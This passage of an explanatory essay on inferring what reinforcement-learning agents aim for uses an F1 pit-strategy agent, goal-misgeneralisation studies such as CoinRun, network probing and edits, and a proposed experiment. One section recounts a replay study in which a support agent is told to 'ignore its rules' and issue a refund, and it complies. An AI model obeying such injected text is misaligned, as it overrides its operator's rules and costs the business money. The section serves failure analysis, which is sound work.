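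Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) offer a similar solution for agents whose training encourages them to keep some randomness in their choices. It requires observing the agent pursue the same reward with two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. More observations of the same kind may not help. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data, and study how the remaining ambiguity affects particular uses. Someone who only wants to produce a good policy needn't choose between two rewards that recommend the same one, but a strategist deciding whether to ignore the agent's advice may have to.

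The solutions that vary the environment assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. If the third driver doesn't attack when the rival runs wide, it may not want to pass, or it may want to but be bad at noticing opportunities. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that without assumptions about the agent's competence, even knowing what it would do in every situation is not enough to determine its reward.

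One can model an agent as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Every agent's behavior therefore fits three odd explanations. The agent may want nothing and follow its policy anyway. It may want, at each moment, only to take the action it takes. Or it may want to avoid that action and always choose what it likes least.

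Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any such program already determines the policy, and each odd explanation takes only a few more instructions to build from the policy, so the odd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Every sensible explanation also has an equally simple opposite. A driver who wants to pass and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants not to pass and always picks the worst action for that goal. Turning the first description into the second takes only two changes of sign.

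Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that simplicity depends on the programming language and that their result is false in some languages, but they argue that it holds in any reasonable one. They also point out that people judge one another's aims all the time and often agree. They explain this by saying that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how rational they are, which can't come from observation alone. Followers of Dennett might add that the odd explanations are useless, because a strategist who is told that a driver wants to do whatever it does learns nothing she couldn't get from the policy itself.

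Engineers know what a trained agent was rewarded for, which helps them rule out some goals. For example, it would be strange to conclude that RSRL is trying to finish last and failing. But knowing the reward only supports the conclusion that RSRL does things that earned reward on its training tracks, and more than one goal can fit that description.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that performed well, then moved them to slightly different environments, where the agents skilfully did the wrong thing. The researchers define this failure, goal misgeneralisation, as occurring when an agent earns little reward in a new environment and its behaviour there fits the pursuit of some goal better than it fits a policy with no goal.

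Their best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Further experiments suggested that the agent had learned to go right rather than to go to the wall.

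A saliency map that highlighted the coin would not have shown that the agent wanted it, because an agent could use the coin as a sign that it was near the end of the level without trying to collect it. Anyone who watched only the training levels would have said that the agent wanted the coin, and such a map would have seemed to confirm this.

Similar failures occurred in other games:

- In a maze where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner, the agent went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
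- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, not counting the cases where the red line was in the way.
- Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

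For the last of these agents, a tall bar for keys would have been correct in both settings, as would the claim that the agent was trying to get keys. The settings differed in whether keys were useful. According to Ward and colleagues, an agent that intends a final outcome also intends the necessary steps towards it. In training, nobody could tell whether the agent collected keys as a step towards the chests or for their own sake.

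Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural test to CoinRun. The ordinary agent kept running to the end even when the coin was directly in front of it, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in varied places did respond to the coin's position, so by the same test they did intend to get it. The conclusion about the ordinary agent may be a little too simple. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and the real agents missed it less often, so the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat.

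The CoinRun agents also had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that forecasts reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to associate reward with a location. An importance plot of the critic's forecast could therefore suggest a goal that didn't guide the agent's actions. RSRL has no separate actor, but many agents do.

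In the CoinRun experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agent's pursuit of the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), shows theoretically how such levels can be too rare for training to correct the goal. The analysis scales rewards from 0 to 1 and assumes that training only gets within some margin of the best possible average. If the share of training levels that separate the two goals is no larger than this margin, training can end with a policy that pursues the wrong one.

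For example, suppose that 1% of training levels separate the goals. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is easy to miss. If 90% of the situations after training separate the goals, and the policy can lose more than 0.5 in each, its average loss can exceed 0.45. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which goals are easier for a network to learn, and the 2% result suggests that a little variety in training sometimes has a large effect.

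Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, which is how much less reward the agent gets than the best policy would get on the same level. An adversary looks for levels where regret is high. For example, if the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. The researchers prove that a policy that nearly minimises worst-case regret also gets nearly the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes failed. The approach also requires a simulator that can produce the revealing levels and a reward that is correct on those levels.

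The Abu Dhabi failure of the Japan-only RSRL looks more like a loss of competence than goal misgeneralisation, because stopping for soft tyres on two consecutive laps serves no obvious goal. A racing agent could still learn the wrong goal. Cars that stay close to the one ahead tend to finish well, so an agent whose only goal was to keep that gap small might do well in most training races. It would choose badly when the best move was to lose 20 seconds in the pits and regain the places later. Its importance plot would probably show a tall bar for Gap Ahead, but so would the plot of an agent whose goal was to finish as high as possible.

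### Undercutting or stopping early

The follow-up study of AI race strategy, published in the journal *Machine Learning*, offers what sounds like direct evidence of an aim. According to a King's College London news release, Antonio Rago and colleagues saw "convincing evidence" of undercutting. The release calls the tactic emergent because nobody had directly trained the models to use it.

The release illustrates an undercut with a pit stop that loses a car 20 seconds. Suppose a car stops when it is 1.5 seconds behind its rival, then laps 2 seconds faster on new tyres than the rival does on worn ones. If the rival stops a lap later, both cars have lost the same 20 seconds, and the car that stopped first is half a second ahead.

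The models reportedly stopped before the car ahead and gained from it, but the release doesn't say how often this happened or how many early stops gained nothing. These numbers matter because an agent with a fixed habit would sometimes do the same. Suppose an agent always stops on lap 17, and the car ahead is equally likely to stop on any lap from 15 to 22. The agent will stop first in five races out of eight. In some of those races it will be close enough to come out ahead, and the replay will look like a well-timed attack.

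In the earlier study by Thomas and colleagues, the version of RSRL trained on Japan and Bahrain usually made its stop in Japan between laps 17 and 20, and the version trained only on Japan usually stopped between laps 16 and 22. An agent that simply followed a timing habit would produce windows like these, but so would one that chose the exact lap within the window based on its rivals.

A tactic differs from a habit in what it responds to. An agent that undercuts on purpose should pit earlier when a rival is within reach than when the road ahead is clear, even if the lap and the tyres are the same. It should no longer pit early once the place is secure or can't be won, for instance because the rival has already pitted. This is the test Ward and colleagues use for intention, with the gained place as the outcome.

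Knowing that the tactic emerged in training doesn't help to decide between the two. Training rewards an agent for its finishing place, so stops that gain places become more likely whether or not the network represents the rival. For comparison, Fieni and colleagues started each of their racing agents with a policy learned for a single car, then added a module that takes account of competitors' behaviour. The resulting agents adapted their pit timing to their opponents, which a fixed habit can't do. Even so, an agent might respond to opponents to avoid traffic rather than to pass anyone.

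### A plan inside the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues found stronger evidence of planning in an agent that plays a different game, Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Like RSRL, the agent was a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning, with no built-in procedure for searching through future moves.

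Bush and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto each square of the board, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed a route for the player and for each box. The routes improved when the agent had extra time to compute before moving, and they developed in a way that resembled a search working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

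A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the network's internal activity to represent a different route, and the agent changed its behaviour to follow it. This evidence is a much better basis for talk of intention than an importance score, because the probes decoded future outcomes rather than present inputs, and the intervention showed that the representation of those outcomes helped to determine the actions. The result also comes closer to what Bratman describes, since the network holds a plan that guides later moves.

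The result may not hold for other agents. Sokoban has a small board and fixed rules, so researchers can say exactly what a plan would be. In RSRL, a plan might be a stop on a certain lap, or an expected position relative to a rival after that stop. To test for one, researchers would have to find that information in RSRL's memory, change it and see whether the car stopped at a different time. Even then, a plan would show what the agent is going to do more clearly than why. If RSRL's memory contained a planned stop on lap 15, the purpose could still be to pass the car ahead or simply to replace worn tyres.

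### Why readers supply an aim

Importance plots contain little information about aims, yet people find aims in them, partly because many readers don't know what the plots show. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used SHAP and another tool to look for common problems in models, observing 11 at work and surveying 197 more. The participants often trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts displayed. A race strategist has probably had less training in reading such charts than these data scientists.

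Someone who doesn't know what a bar measures has to guess its meaning, and purposes come readily to mind. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about. Nearly everyone described the shapes as characters who chased, fought and hid.

Balint Gyevnar and colleagues found a similar preference in a setting closer to racing. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), they showed 54 people videos of road scenes and asked them to explain what a vehicle did. Some explanations described the mechanism, some what would have happened otherwise, and some a purpose, such as reaching an exit. A larger group then rated the explanations. The more an explanation seemed to be about purpose, the better and more trustworthy people found it, and no other feature they rated predicted quality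 as well. The result was the same whether people believed a computer or a human was driving.

Neither study asked people to interpret an agent's importance plot, so the link to RSRL is indirect. But the vehicle study points to a risk in evaluating explanations. If developers ask strategists which account of lap 10 is clearest or most convincing, the strategists will probably choose "it is trying to catch the car ahead" over "this output depends on the gap", even if the agent isn't trying to catch anyone.

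## How to test a reading of the plot

Each of the four claims about Gap Ahead predicts something about RSRL that could turn out to be false.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap Ahead has the largest attribution | It ranks first by a clear margin in repeated calculations with the same output and background | Another feature ranks first |
| RSRL's action depends on the gap | The action changes when only the gap changes | The action is the same at every possible gap |
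| RSRL attends to the car ahead | The network's memory contains information about that car, and altering the information changes the action | Altering the information makes no difference |
| RSRL is trying to pass the car ahead | It stops early when that could gain the place, and not when it couldn't | It stops early either way |

A claim can only be tested on laps where it predicts something. An agent that undercuts whenever it can might stay out on lap 10 at every gap because lap 10 is too early to stop. That would show that the gap didn't decide the lap-10 action, but the agent could still be trying to pass the car ahead. In the test for attention, researchers may find no information about the car ahead in the network's memory because they looked for it in the wrong way.

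### An experiment on the gap to the car ahead

The experiment described here is a proposal, and nobody has published results from one like it on RSRL. Running it would require Mercedes' proprietary race simulator.

Suppose RSRL's car is fifth and the third-placed car is 10 seconds ahead of it. The experimenter puts the fourth-placed car at different points between them, so that Gap Ahead takes values from 1 to 9 seconds. RSRL's position, its gap to the leader and its gap to the car behind stay the same. This wouldn't work from second place, where the gaps to the car ahead and the leader are always equal. The range includes values on both sides of 4.56 seconds, where the decision tree that Thomas and colleagues fitted to RSRL splits its laps.

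The experimenter does this on lap 10 and again near the pit window. The tree splits at lap 15, so laps 12 to 18 are a reasonable place to start. The laps on which RSRL stops in ordinary simulated races would be a better guide, because the tree predicts stops badly.

RSRL's memory also contains the earlier laps, which have to fit the new gap. In one version, the experimenter changes the gap only on lap 10, as if the rival had run wide. In another, the experimenter rebuilds the rival's earlier laps so that the gap reaches its new value gradually, then runs the network through all ten laps again. Comparing a car that has closed to 3 seconds with one that has dropped back to 3 seconds would show whether RSRL responds to the trend as well as to the current gap.

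For each gap g, the experimenter records the chosen action, the four action values and the advantage of stopping:

$$D(g) = \max\bigl(Q_{\text{soft}},\, Q_{\text{medium}},\, Q_{\text{hard}}\bigr) - Q_{\text{stay out}}$$

RSRL stops when D is positive. The possible roles of the gap lead to different predictions.

| Role of the gap | Value of staying out | D | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only informs the forecast | Changes with the gap | Stays about the same | The same at every gap |
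| It changes the pit decision | May change | Changes sign at some gap | Switches between staying out and stopping |
| It serves an undercut | May change | Becomes positive on an earlier lap if the rival is within reach | Stops early only if that could gain the place |

D will never be perfectly flat, so the experimenter needs to decide beforehand how much movement matters. One way is to compare it with the effect of waiting a lap. If D normally rises by 10 per lap near the pit window, a gap effect of 3 would rarely change when RSRL stops, while an effect of 30 would move the stop by about three laps. D could also move on lap 10 without changing sign, in which case the gap would affect how strongly RSRL prefers to stay out but not what it does on that lap.

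Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, ran a similar test on an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They changed one or two facts in a game state, kept the rest fixed, and specified which version should get the highest forecast of future reward. For example, a diamond is useful only to an agent with an iron pickaxe, so they predicted that a state with both would get a higher forecast than the same state missing the diamond, the pickaxe or both. This held in 95.61% of cases. The equivalent prediction for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, held in 87.67% of cases.

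The prediction would also come true if diamonds and pickaxes each raised the forecast separately, even if the network hadn't learned that a pickaxe is needed to mine diamonds. But Naderi and colleagues found that giving the agent a late-game inventory lowered the forecast in 89.1% of paired comparisons, because an agent with more tools has fewer rewards left to collect. A pickaxe therefore probably lowers the forecast unless there is something to use it on, which makes their interpretation more convincing. The tests cover only the forecast, and a separate actor chooses this agent's actions, as in the CoinRun agents. RSRL has no separate actor, so a test on its action values would show more about its behaviour.

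### Removing the benefit of an undercut

To test for an undercut, the experimenter would make stopping first useless and see whether the early stop disappears. This works only if the agent can detect the change. If the experimenter programmed the rival to pit on the same lap as RSRL, going first would never gain anything, but RSRL's inputs wouldn't reveal this beforehand. It would therefore stop on the same lap as before, even if its only aim were to pass. Using a rival that has already stopped presents a similar problem, because RSRL has no input for other cars' tyres and its memory would contain at most some clues from earlier changes in position and gap.

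The experimenter could instead train some copies of RSRL further in the ordinary simulator and others in the altered one. If only the copies in the altered simulator gave up the early stop, that would suggest that training had maintained the stop because it gained places. But further training can remove a habit that no longer helps as well as change an aim, so this result would show how the early stop had been useful without establishing what the original network was trying to do.

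The Crafter study shows why the change has to be specific. The agent ended 69.0% of its games by entering lava. Losing health reduced its reward, but dying in lava did not, and Naderi and colleagues concluded that the agent entered the lava because it expected to lose health. When they added a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour stopped. But that penalty would discourage an agent from entering lava almost regardless of its reason for doing so, so removing the penalty for losing health would have been a better test of their explanation. Likewise, an undercut test should remove the benefit of stopping early, not punish early stops.

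The agents that Méndez and Thraves trained would be better subjects for this part of the experiment. The code and trained models are public, and the inputs include the compound and age of every car's tyres. The experimenter could keep the gap constant and give the rival either worn or new tyres. Stopping first gains little against a rival on new tyres, so an agent that undercuts should stop early only when the rival's tyres are worn. An agent that outputs action probabilities has no D, but the experimenter can instead use the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of stopping and the probability of staying out.

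Even then, the agent might be stopping early to escape a slow car, since a rival on worn tyres also holds up the car behind. Testing the agent behind a slow car that isn't competing for the place, such as a backmarker, would separate the two explanations if the simulator and the agent's inputs both included such cars.

### Mistakes to avoid

Entering new gaps directly into the network could create laps that can't happen, and critics make the same objection to marginal attribution. Moving cars in the simulator avoids most of this problem. But RSRL's preprocessing limits gaps to a fixed range, so two different gaps can produce the same input if both are very large.

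Drivers lose time when they follow closely, so a closer rival may also change the lap times that RSRL receives. In Méndez and Thraves' lap-time model, the car ahead has 37% of its maximum effect at a gap of one second and less than 2% at four seconds. The model has a separate effect for gaps of up to a second, where the rules let the following driver open the rear wing to go faster on some straights. The experimenter should keep the lap-time input fixed to test whether the network uses the gap itself, but change it along with the gap to test what happens when a rival is really closer. Naderi and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by excluding states in which the agent had the materials to make the missing iron pickaxe, because a diamond is valuable there as well.

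Memory makes it harder to repeat a situation exactly, because restoring the fourteen inputs from lap 10 doesn't restore what RSRL has stored from earlier laps. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a suitable standard from physics simulations, in which two runs start from an identical snapshot and differ by exactly one change. The snapshot includes how long objects have been touching, because many tasks count as solved only after sustained contact. A snapshot for RSRL would also have to include the network's memory. If the experimenter also wants to compare how the races end, both runs should use the same random events, so that an accident on lap 12 happens in both or neither.

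A test on one race can show that the gap changed a decision, but not how often it does. If the action never changes in 30 independent races, the true rate could still be as high as about 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 races, the limit falls to about 1%. Laps from the same race don't count as independent. Picking laps at random would be inefficient, since RSRL stays out on 93% of laps and many of those decisions are probably not close. The experimenter should include laps just before RSRL's own stops, and choose all the laps before seeing any results.

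### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, edited an agent to test a claim drawn from an attribution map. The agent played the original version of CoinRun, where the hazards include buzzsaws and moving enemies. They used Integrated Gradients to attribute the agent's forecast of success to activity in a middle layer of the network, then grouped the results into a few patterns. One pattern responded to buzzsaws, another to enemies moving left, and another to coins.

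If the agent uses the buzzsaw pattern to avoid buzzsaws, removing that pattern should make it run into them. Hilton and colleagues altered the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received the pattern. If v is the pattern's direction in the layer's activity, the edit multiplies the activity by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\mathsf{T}}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the activity that lies along v and keeps everything at right angles to it. They made a separate edit for enemies moving left, then tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed because of each hazard.

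| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged. This is strong evidence that the agent's actions depend on the pattern and that the pattern relates specifically to buzzsaws. The attributions explained the forecast, but the researchers counted collisions, so the result also connects the forecast to behaviour.

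The other edit was less precise. Hilton and colleagues report no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but failures from enemies moving right rose from 12 levels to 97, too large an increase to be chance. They note that enemies can change direction, which may explain the increase. Neither edit completely stopped the agent from detecting the obstacle it targeted. The buzzsaw edit caused only about 39% of the extra failures that invisible buzzsaws did, and repeated edits raised this to about 50% before other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

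The same maps gave positive attributions to the coin, but the researchers didn't test the coin pattern by editing it. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) put the published network in levels with the coin away from the end, and it ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues later found, over 950 images, that a visible coin made no discernible difference to their own agent's forecasts. They also built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although its forecast was highest just before the wall.

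Hilton and colleagues had already described how this could happen. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a network that should raise its forecast by 2 percentage points there could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The forecasts would be almost the same on every training level, but the attributions would be very different. In a comment on the 2021 post, Jacob Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he pointed out that its test levels lacked the speed display that the published network had seen in training, so they were more unfamiliar than the experimenters may have realised.

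Other researchers have since found the same failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated it and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins in any position. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) studied an agent whose internal state didn't seem to represent the coin at all. Hilton and colleagues' network did have a pattern that responded to coins, but separately trained networks can differ in this.

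Editing RSRL in the same way might be difficult, because its Bahrain specialist was trained on a single track, and Hilton and colleagues could interpret far fewer patterns in agents trained on only 100 levels. However, they consider the link between varied training and interpretable patterns "highly unproven".

### Showing what each stop would lead to

A strategist may not need to know which inputs the agent uses or what it is aiming for if she can see what would probably happen after each action. Méndez and Thraves built a tool that shows her this. For each of the four actions, it forces that action on the current lap, lets the trained agent make all later decisions, and simulates the rest of the race 500 times.

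The main example is lap 7 of the 2024 Saudi Arabian Grand Prix, with the agent choosing the strategy from Lando Norris's starting position. The simulated car is sixth on soft tyres when a safety car comes out. Stopping for medium tyres earns 12.13 championship points on average. Hard tyres earn 0.54 fewer, another set of soft tyres 2.05 fewer, and staying out 2.23 fewer. A strategist who prefers hard tyres because of the weather forecast can see that she would lose little by choosing them.

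The tool can also show that the agent's advice is bad. For Fernando Alonso's race in Bahrain, the agent recommended hard tyres from lap 35 onwards, but staying out did better in the simulations on laps 35 and 36. Over eight races, the agent agreed with the team's decision on 94% of laps, mostly because neither would have stopped. They disagreed on 28 laps, and the difference was clear on 12. The agent's choice was better on seven of these, by 0.73 points on average, and the team's was better on five, by 0.23.

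None of this explains why the agent recommended a particular action. An agent that responds to its rival and one that always stops on lap 17 could recommend the same stop, and the simulated results would look equally good. The results also depend on the agent's later decisions, so an action can look worse than it is because the agent handles the following laps badly. The simulated rivals don't respond strategically to the agent, so the tool could exaggerate the benefit of an undercut that a real team would counter. Méndez and Thraves haven't yet evaluated the tool with practising strategists.

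Still, the tool could help the strategist who learns over the radio that the car ahead will soon retire. The simulator can already make a rival retire on a given lap, so someone could add news of the retirement and compare the actions again. The tool could also improve the undercut experiment by showing in which situations stopping first gains a place.

### Replaying a language-model agent

Agents built on language models act in steps, and people investigating a failure usually want to know which step caused it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out the earlier decision.

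Shah's method goes back to one step of the recorded run, changes it and lets the agent continue. It can sample the agent's decision again, force a different decision, replace the result of a tool, edit the history or switch to another model. Language models choose partly at random, so the method runs many continuations and compares how often they end badly.

Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, which can make a harmless early step look influential. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically significant effect. However, enough extra runs could reveal a tiny effect at a later step and move the blame there.

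Shah validated the method on artificial examples with known answers. In one, a single step was decisive and the method found it. In another, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong, which each did 30% of the time when redrawn. The chance of failure was 9% with both steps redrawn and 100% with both held at their bad values, a combined effect of 0.91. The method's Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about zero for an irrelevant third, and they summed to 0.909. Redrawing one step at a time counts some of the effect twice, because redrawing the first step also redraws the second. Redrawing the first lowers the chance of failure by 0.91 and redrawing only the second lowers it by 0.70, for a total of 1.61.

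These checks show that the calculations work in very simple cases, but Shah doesn't report how accurate the method is on a collection of real failures. The demonstrations use simulated tools, because repeating a step that issues a real refund would issue another one. Redrawing a decision would change nothing for RSRL, which always takes the action with the highest value, so the experimenter would have to force another action or change an earlier observation.

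### Reporting the plot and wording the claim

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions:

1. The model and the output explained.
2. What counts as a feature, and whether the display drops signs or rescales values.
3. The background.
4. How the method treats missing features.
5. The sampling procedure, or the path for methods such as Integrated Gradients.
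6. Which axioms hold.
7. The number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty.
8. Whether the attributions change when someone scrambles the model's weights or its training labels.
9. A measure of how faithful or stable the attributions are.
10. The known problems that could apply.

They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. In their examples, all ten answers fit into a paragraph. Thomas and colleagues leave out the output, the background and the number of samples for the RSRL plot.

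A study could satisfy every item on the checklist without testing how changing a feature affects the agent's behavior, so the checklist mainly supports the claim about attribution. A report on an agent should also specify which actions the plot compares, if any, and how many earlier time steps each bar covers.

Sarpong and Commey also list claims that applied papers make but attributions don't support without strong further assumptions. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its bar. In the earlier two-feature example, the small gap had an attribution of 2.75, but widening the gap would have changed the output by 6.

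For RSRL, the following wordings would claim no more than the evidence allows. The letters stand for details that the experimenter would fill in.

| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| A plot of one action value | "Compared with background B, Gap Ahead accounts for X points of the value RSRL gave to staying out on lap 10." |
| A plot of the difference between two action values | "Compared with background B, Gap Ahead accounts for X points of RSRL's preference for staying out over fitting medium tyres." |
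| A change to the gap alone | "Reducing the gap from 5 seconds to 1 made RSRL stop in N of the M situations tested." |
| A change to information in the network's memory | "RSRL's memory contains information about how close the next rival is, and changing it altered the lap of the stop in N of M races." |
| Removal of the benefit of an undercut | "In the races tested, RSRL stopped early behind a rival when this could gain the place, and not when it couldn't." |

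If the last result also held for new rivals and tracks, and escaping traffic didn't explain it, an engineer could reasonably say that RSRL was trying to pass the car ahead.
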